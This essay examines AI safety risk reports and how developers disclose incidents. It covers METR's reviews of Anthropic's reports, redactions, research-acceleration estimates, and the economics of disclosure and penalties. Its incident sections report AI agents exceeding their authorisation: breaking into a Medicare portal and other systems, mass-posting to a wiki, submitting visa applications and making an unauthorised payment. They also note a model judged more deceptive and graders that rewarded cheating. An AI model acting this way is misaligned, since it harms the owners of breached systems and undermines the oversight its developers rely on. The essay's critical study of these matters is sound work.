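METR reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports in 2026, with different access each time. In March it read an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the report's evidence as generally clear, but says further analysis would have improved some parts.

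METR was more critical of a section in Anthropic's February risk report. The company had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff, but METR thought the survey had too few participants and too few possible answers to provide much evidence about risk.

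METR also found that Anthropic's summary of the survey mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no". A single answer matters in a small survey, and a reader who saw only the summary could not have noticed the error.

A report can also leave out evidence without redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask for comment on any specific redactions in the February report. Yet the report relied heavily on tests, monitoring and survey answers that the company had not published. METR saw some of this material through other work with Anthropic but did not judge whether the company was right to leave it out.

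For one review in October, METR's evaluators had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review of the August report as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Reviewers who have only a report can find a gap in its argument, but they would have missed the miscounted survey answer because they had no survey answers to count.

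### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had far better access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had told the public in its August 14, 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a doubling in the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems.

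The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's early measures implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

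METR therefore thought the public report had understated the acceleration. It agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by then.

Anthropic accurately reported that its best estimate was below its threshold of 2, but it left out that it was close to the threshold and unsure which side it was on. The estimate was 1.97, a gap of 1.5%, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. A checklist wouldn't have caught the omission, because Anthropic had answered the question. California's ban on misleading statements might not have either, because the company could argue that it had reported its central estimate in good faith. METR caught it by reading the two versions side by side.

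The public did not learn of the difference until almost 12 weeks after Anthropic published the report. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

### What outside access added

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on its wider assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its access as "unprecedented". The access included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

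METR's main public measurement used a score that combines the results of many tests. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty about each model's score. Under other reasonable choices of method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The data on unreleased models made that much harder to believe, and raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had given in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

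METR could also investigate what caused the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training computation and guessed, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. An outsider with only published test scores could not have told these explanations apart.

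METR's estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer in its analysis. METR suggested this could be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do. METR based its overall judgement of about two on other evidence as well as these scores, but Anthropic redacted most of that other evidence.

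The redactions covered some of the most important steps in the argument. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR could give its view that AI was behind most of the acceleration, but not its reasons. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

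Redactions on this scale were new. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four developers in its earlier study of loss of control, including Anthropic, had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. The subject probably explains the difference, because a rival would gain much more from learning how a company speeds up its research than from embarrassing evidence that it monitors its agents poorly.

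Outsiders can still test whether the published numbers are consistent. Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, did this with an informal poll in which Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Even such a large speedup could be consistent with a doubling in overall progress, because progress depends on computing power as well as better methods. Cotra estimated that a doubling would require methods to improve two to three times as fast. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour.

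That gives a range of four to nine times. Cotra raised it to perhaps ten because researchers who work faster also run out of easy ideas sooner. The result is close to the staff's own figure, but the agreement is weak evidence because the calculation depends on rough assumptions and the staff's figure came from an emoji vote in a chat program, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

### What Anthropic said afterwards

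Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's safety framework, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the withheld details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to ask for the full report. Anthropic refused a week later. White (2026), who runs the company's British and Irish business, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. White also accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

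Byrne (2026) answered the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that the company might have good reason not to publish the material but saw no reason why a parliamentary committee could not read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11 and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with each other ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is hard to answer if the only danger is publication. The risk of a leak justifies having the committee's advisers read the evidence in a secure room, but not refusing them access. Mowshowitz also wants the US Congress to see the full report, and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it.

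Anthropic's agreement with METR doesn't settle whether the estimate is right. The company supplied the data and was about to sell shares when METR published. Investors might well have welcomed the news that its models were improving twice as fast. People who suspect AI companies of exaggerating their progress therefore have as much reason to want the evidence as people who suspect them of hiding progress.

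### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' employees. Gyges thinks many of these staff would have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any access it has given.

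Gyges wrote this in September, and METR has since given some evidence of independence by saying publicly that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its report and hidden most of the best evidence. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have done either. But the complaint about power still applies, because METR could report a redaction but not reverse it, and it needs Anthropic's permission to come back. Financial auditors also depend on their clients, but a listed company is required to have an auditor.

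### Mistakes the company didn't know about

Outsiders who compare a report with the company's private evidence will miss an error that is in both. A commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an example. Anthropic disclosed that it had previously failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. It then revised its earlier assessment of the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons.

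Anthropic presumably believed its earlier assessment when it published it. A reviewer who read every internal document might have believed it too, if the documents described safeguards that were supposed to be running. To catch a fault like this, somebody has to test the safeguards directly, for example by regularly sending forbidden requests through every route into the model and checking that the classifiers respond.

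Tests can also stop being informative, to auditors as well as to the company, when models reach the top scores. According to the same commentary, Anthropic became less confident in its "low" rating for automated research partly because its models had reached the top scores on its best tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some ways it could be wrong. The company's models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, or might recognise tests more often. The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which is a questionable check because the report is about whether Claude can be trusted.

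Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had doubted these reports would be useful but changed his mind because Anthropic voluntarily revealed so much, some of it alarming. His approval depends on the assumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic's disclosure of the classifier gap is some evidence for that assumption, since a company determined to hide its failures would probably not have disclosed one that no outsider had noticed.

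## What a developer gains and loses by disclosing a problem

No outsider had noticed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, so the company could probably have kept quiet about it. But in separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that people should treat a company's silence as bad news. In this theory, a company that expects them to will disclose anything better than the worst news it could have. Economists call this "unravelling". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains that the company with the best news discloses first, followed by companies with progressively worse news.

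### Three developers and their silence

Suppose three developers have a 1%, an 8% and a 12% chance of causing a serious incident in the next year. Customers know these three figures but not which developer each one belongs to, and they prefer to buy from a safer company. If nobody publishes anything, customers can only assume that each developer has the average risk of 7%. The safest developer loses business this way, so it publishes evidence that its risk is 1%. Customers then work out that the other two average 10%, so the developer at 8% publishes as well. The riskiest developer stays silent, but customers can now infer that its risk is 12%.

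If companies behaved like this, governments would have little need to require disclosure. But the argument rests on strong assumptions. Suijs, writing about companies and their investors, notes that it holds only if disclosure is truthful and costless. Customers must also know that the company has something to disclose.

The cost of publishing can stop this process early. Suppose that publishing its risk loses a developer as much business as appearing five percentage points riskier would. The safest developer, at 1%, still publishes, because it then does as well as a company thought to be at 6%, while customers would assume 7% if it stayed silent. A developer at 8% would do as badly as one thought to be at 13% if it published. Customers would assume at most 12% if it stayed silent, so it doesn't publish, and they can't tell it apart from the riskiest developer.

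Silence also does a developer less harm when customers can't tell whether it has anything to hide. Imagine six developers, two each at 1%, 8% and 12% risk, and suppose that one of each pair has never measured its risk. The two that know they are at 1% and 8% publish their figures. The four silent developers have risks of 1%, 8%, 12% and 12%, which average 8.25%. Customers who can't tell these four apart would judge each by that average, so the developer that knows it is at 12% looks safer than it is.

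*Silence is Safest* adds that a company may prefer to say nothing if it doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. AI developers have several audiences. News that a company's models are speeding up its research might please investors but alarm a regulator.

Most of these assumptions fail for AI developers. The owner of a website can confirm that a model broke into it, but nobody outside the developer can confirm that nothing else went wrong. Customers seldom know what a developer has found in its logs, and the developer may not have looked. Disclosure can also help competitors and bring legal trouble. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how much it matters that these assumptions fail.

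### OpenAI's published incidents

OpenAI began publishing incidents regularly after outsiders exposed one it had kept quiet about. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki, which had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish rules for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo that it was "past time for us to define standards".

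Fortune (2026) found that no American law required OpenAI to report the episode, although the European Union's AI Act may have. The European Commission said it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that legislators should make sure the public hears about the next incident, whichever company causes it.

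On September 16, OpenAI published six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October its public list had grown to 19 cases. Most of them had happened in May or June, months before the company discovered or disclosed them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI said it had since blocked its models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring.

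Publishing the details may also help a developer find the cause. Yoshua Bengio suggested in September that the Hugging Face break-in may have happened because automated graders had rewarded cheating in earlier training. One of the cases OpenAI published in October fits that explanation. A model got round a government website's access controls, and the automated grader did not consistently treat this as a problem. Outsiders could not have made that comparison if OpenAI had not published the case.

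The wiki episode partly supports the theory, since OpenAI started to disclose more once people had a reason to distrust its silence. But people had that reason only because the agents had left thousands of posts on a public website, and many incidents leave no such public evidence.

### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs by the company's agents. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security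 tips from the public.

The agency first saw the email about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's senior cybersecurity officials. Some government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare breach public in late September. He said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Much of the anger was about the delay (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

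OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency about the breach. It apparently took up to 54 days to find the breach, then at least 29 more to report it. The delay after discovery is harder to excuse. An email was also a strange way to tell a foreign government that OpenAI's agent had broken into a public system, though it did explain what the agent had done and offer evidence.

The government learned of the breach from OpenAI. If the company had deleted its record and said nothing, Australians might never have been angry with it. A developer could draw the unfortunate lesson that hiding a problem is safer than disclosing it.

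### Anthropic's searches and OpenAI's shelved model

Days after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reported three break-ins by its own models. This looks like a small case of unravelling, since one company's disclosure gave people a reason to wonder about the other. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

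On October 9 Anthropic published a further set of milder cases. Claude had submitted forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data and exploited a basic software flaw. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It left out the organisations' names, partly because they had asked it to. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

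The White House's AI task force responded the same day. It described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, and announced that every AI company must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the statement, which says this is "not optional" but names no penalty for refusing. One of Anthropic's models had submitted 20 visa applications, none of which the State Department processed.

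Anthropic was publicly criticized about two weeks after it found the incidents, but it also gained a rule that its competitors are supposed to follow. The rule carries no penalties, so it mainly affects companies that would have reported anyway.

The delays in four of these cases had a common pattern:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When it told outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
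| Medicare breach (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Unauthorised payment during a test (OpenAI) | June 26 | September | Mid-October, on its public list |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | By September 9 |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | October 8 |

In most of these cases, the developer took longer to notice the incident than to tell anyone about it afterward. A legal deadline that starts at discovery, like California's, would not shorten the first delay. Shortening it would require developers to monitor their agents better and someone to check that they did.

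OpenAI also disclosed a problem it had found before releasing a model. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

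OpenAI gave up a product launch by holding back the model. It would have lost the launch even without giving a reason, so explaining why added only the embarrassment of admitting the fault, and it let people see that OpenAI had acted on a bad test result. A company that discloses a break-in months later cannot point to a similar decision, because someone else has already suffered the consequences.

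### An investigation and two lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On October 14 it sent each company more than 50 pages of demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, explains that the agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Also on October 14, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

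The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. People at other AI companies also received such demands, but the agency did not name the companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

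It isn't clear that the companies' candour caused the FTC's investigation. Their models' break-ins to other organisations' systems would justify one anyway, and *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) links the investigation to scrutiny of incidents the companies had not previously disclosed. But the first two companies to receive subpoenas were the two that had published accounts of such break-ins, and competitors will notice that when deciding whether to publish their own incidents.

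The FTC's interest in marketing may also affect what developers promise. A company deceives customers if it promises something untrue, so an incident creates more legal risk for a developer that has advertised its safeguards than for one that has promised nothing. This usefully discourages false reassurance, but it could also discourage specific safety commitments that outsiders can check.

In September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down AI development in breach of competition law. Their evidence was largely public, including a September 12 essay in which Amodei urged companies to cooperate on a slowdown and statements of agreement that day from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*,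 reports that the complaint also cites the July statement by employees of several leading developers. The subscribers argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of what they pay for.

The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Under their theory, a developer can publish an alarming test result and delay its own model without breaking the law. The legal problem arises when it says it will slow down if its rivals do, which is the offer that a company worried about losing a race would most want to make.

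Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five developers on November 12 to stop them building more advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Such public warnings make it hard for an executive to argue in court that nobody foresaw the danger, a defense that an executive who had disclosed less might still try.

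### Penalties for harm, for delay and for speaking

These cases mix different kinds of penalty, which affect a developer's willingness to disclose in different ways. A penalty for harm, such as paying to repair a hacked system, should be the same however people learn about the incident. A penalty for delay encourages a company to disclose sooner, but a penalty for disclosing, which a silent company avoids, discourages it from disclosing at all.

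Suppose an incident would cost a developer $10 million in penalties for the harm, and publishing it would cost another $2 million in lawsuits and lost business. Prompt disclosure would then cost $12 million. If outsiders have only a 20% chance of discovering the incident, a developer that stays silent can expect to pay 20% of the $10 million, plus 20% of any penalty for delay. Disclosure would be cheaper only if the penalty for delay exceeded $50 million. If auditors raised the chance of discovery to 80%, a penalty above $5 million would be enough.

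The figures are invented, but they illustrate why angry statements from governments may achieve little. The White House said it would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Albanese also complained about it, but neither has a reliable way to find incidents that a company hides. California's maximum fine for breaking its disclosure law is $1 million. Better detection would do more than harsher language. The fourth break-in at Anthropic suggests that detection can improve even before an auditor finds anything, because staff found the missing transcripts while preparing to share records with METR.

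Penalties for speaking are harder to remove. A court considering whether a company acted recklessly can't sensibly ignore its chief executive's statement that the product might kill everyone. But if public warnings count only against the people who make them, lawyers will advise against making them. Judges can reduce this problem by giving as much weight to what a company's internal documents show it knew as to what it said in public, so that keeping quiet offers less protection.

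### Protected reporting

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by promising lenient treatment to people who report mistakes. American pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and its staff remove names before sharing what they learn. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does regulate airlines, may still find that a pilot broke a rule. But it won't fine pilots or suspend their licences if they reported the mistake within ten days, didn't make it deliberately and have had no violation in the past five years. The system doesn't protect anyone who reports a crime or an accident.

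The FAA's separate programme for companies is a closer match for AI. An airline that discovers it has accidentally broken a safety rule can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA promptly, before the agency finds out some other way, and fixes the cause.

This would suit near misses at AI developers, such as a model that escapes from a test but is caught before it reaches anyone else's computers. Outsiders would almost never discover such an incident, so the threat of punishment gives developers little reason to report it. In the example above, cancelling the penalties for the harm would cut the cost of prompt disclosure from $12 million to $2 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, any penalty for delay would then make disclosure the cheaper choice. If the chance were much smaller, the regulator would also have to keep the report confidential, so that the developer avoids the $2 million cost of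 publication.

It would suit the Medicare breach less well. Like an aviation accident, the breach affected someone outside the company, and the victim should not lose the right to compensation because the company reported it. The company could be protected from a regulator's fine but not from the victim's claim. That protection should also end if the company keeps making the same mistake, because otherwise a developer could treat each report as permission for the next incident.

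Anonymity would be difficult too. NASA can disguise one pilot among many thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a detailed account of an incident might easily identify the developer. The public would probably see only summaries that combine several cases. Developers would also want to send their reports to an organisation that can't punish them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could collect the reports as NASA does, but the SAFE AI Act would give it the power to restrict developers, who might then be less frank.

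Forecasts need a different kind of protection, because a company that warns of a future danger has no accident to report. American securities law shields some company forecasts from investors' lawsuits if they come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. That protection doesn't apply to a company's first public share offering, so Anthropic could not have relied on it for its prospectus. Legislators could write a similar rule for honest estimates of catastrophic risk, while leaving companies liable for forecasts they knew were false.

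Such a rule would not resolve the September lawsuit, which is about an alleged agreement between competitors. Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay and suggested that the government mediate discussions between developers "or at least enable" them. An official overseeing those discussions could let companies compare evidence of danger while checking that they did not also agree on prices or divide up customers.
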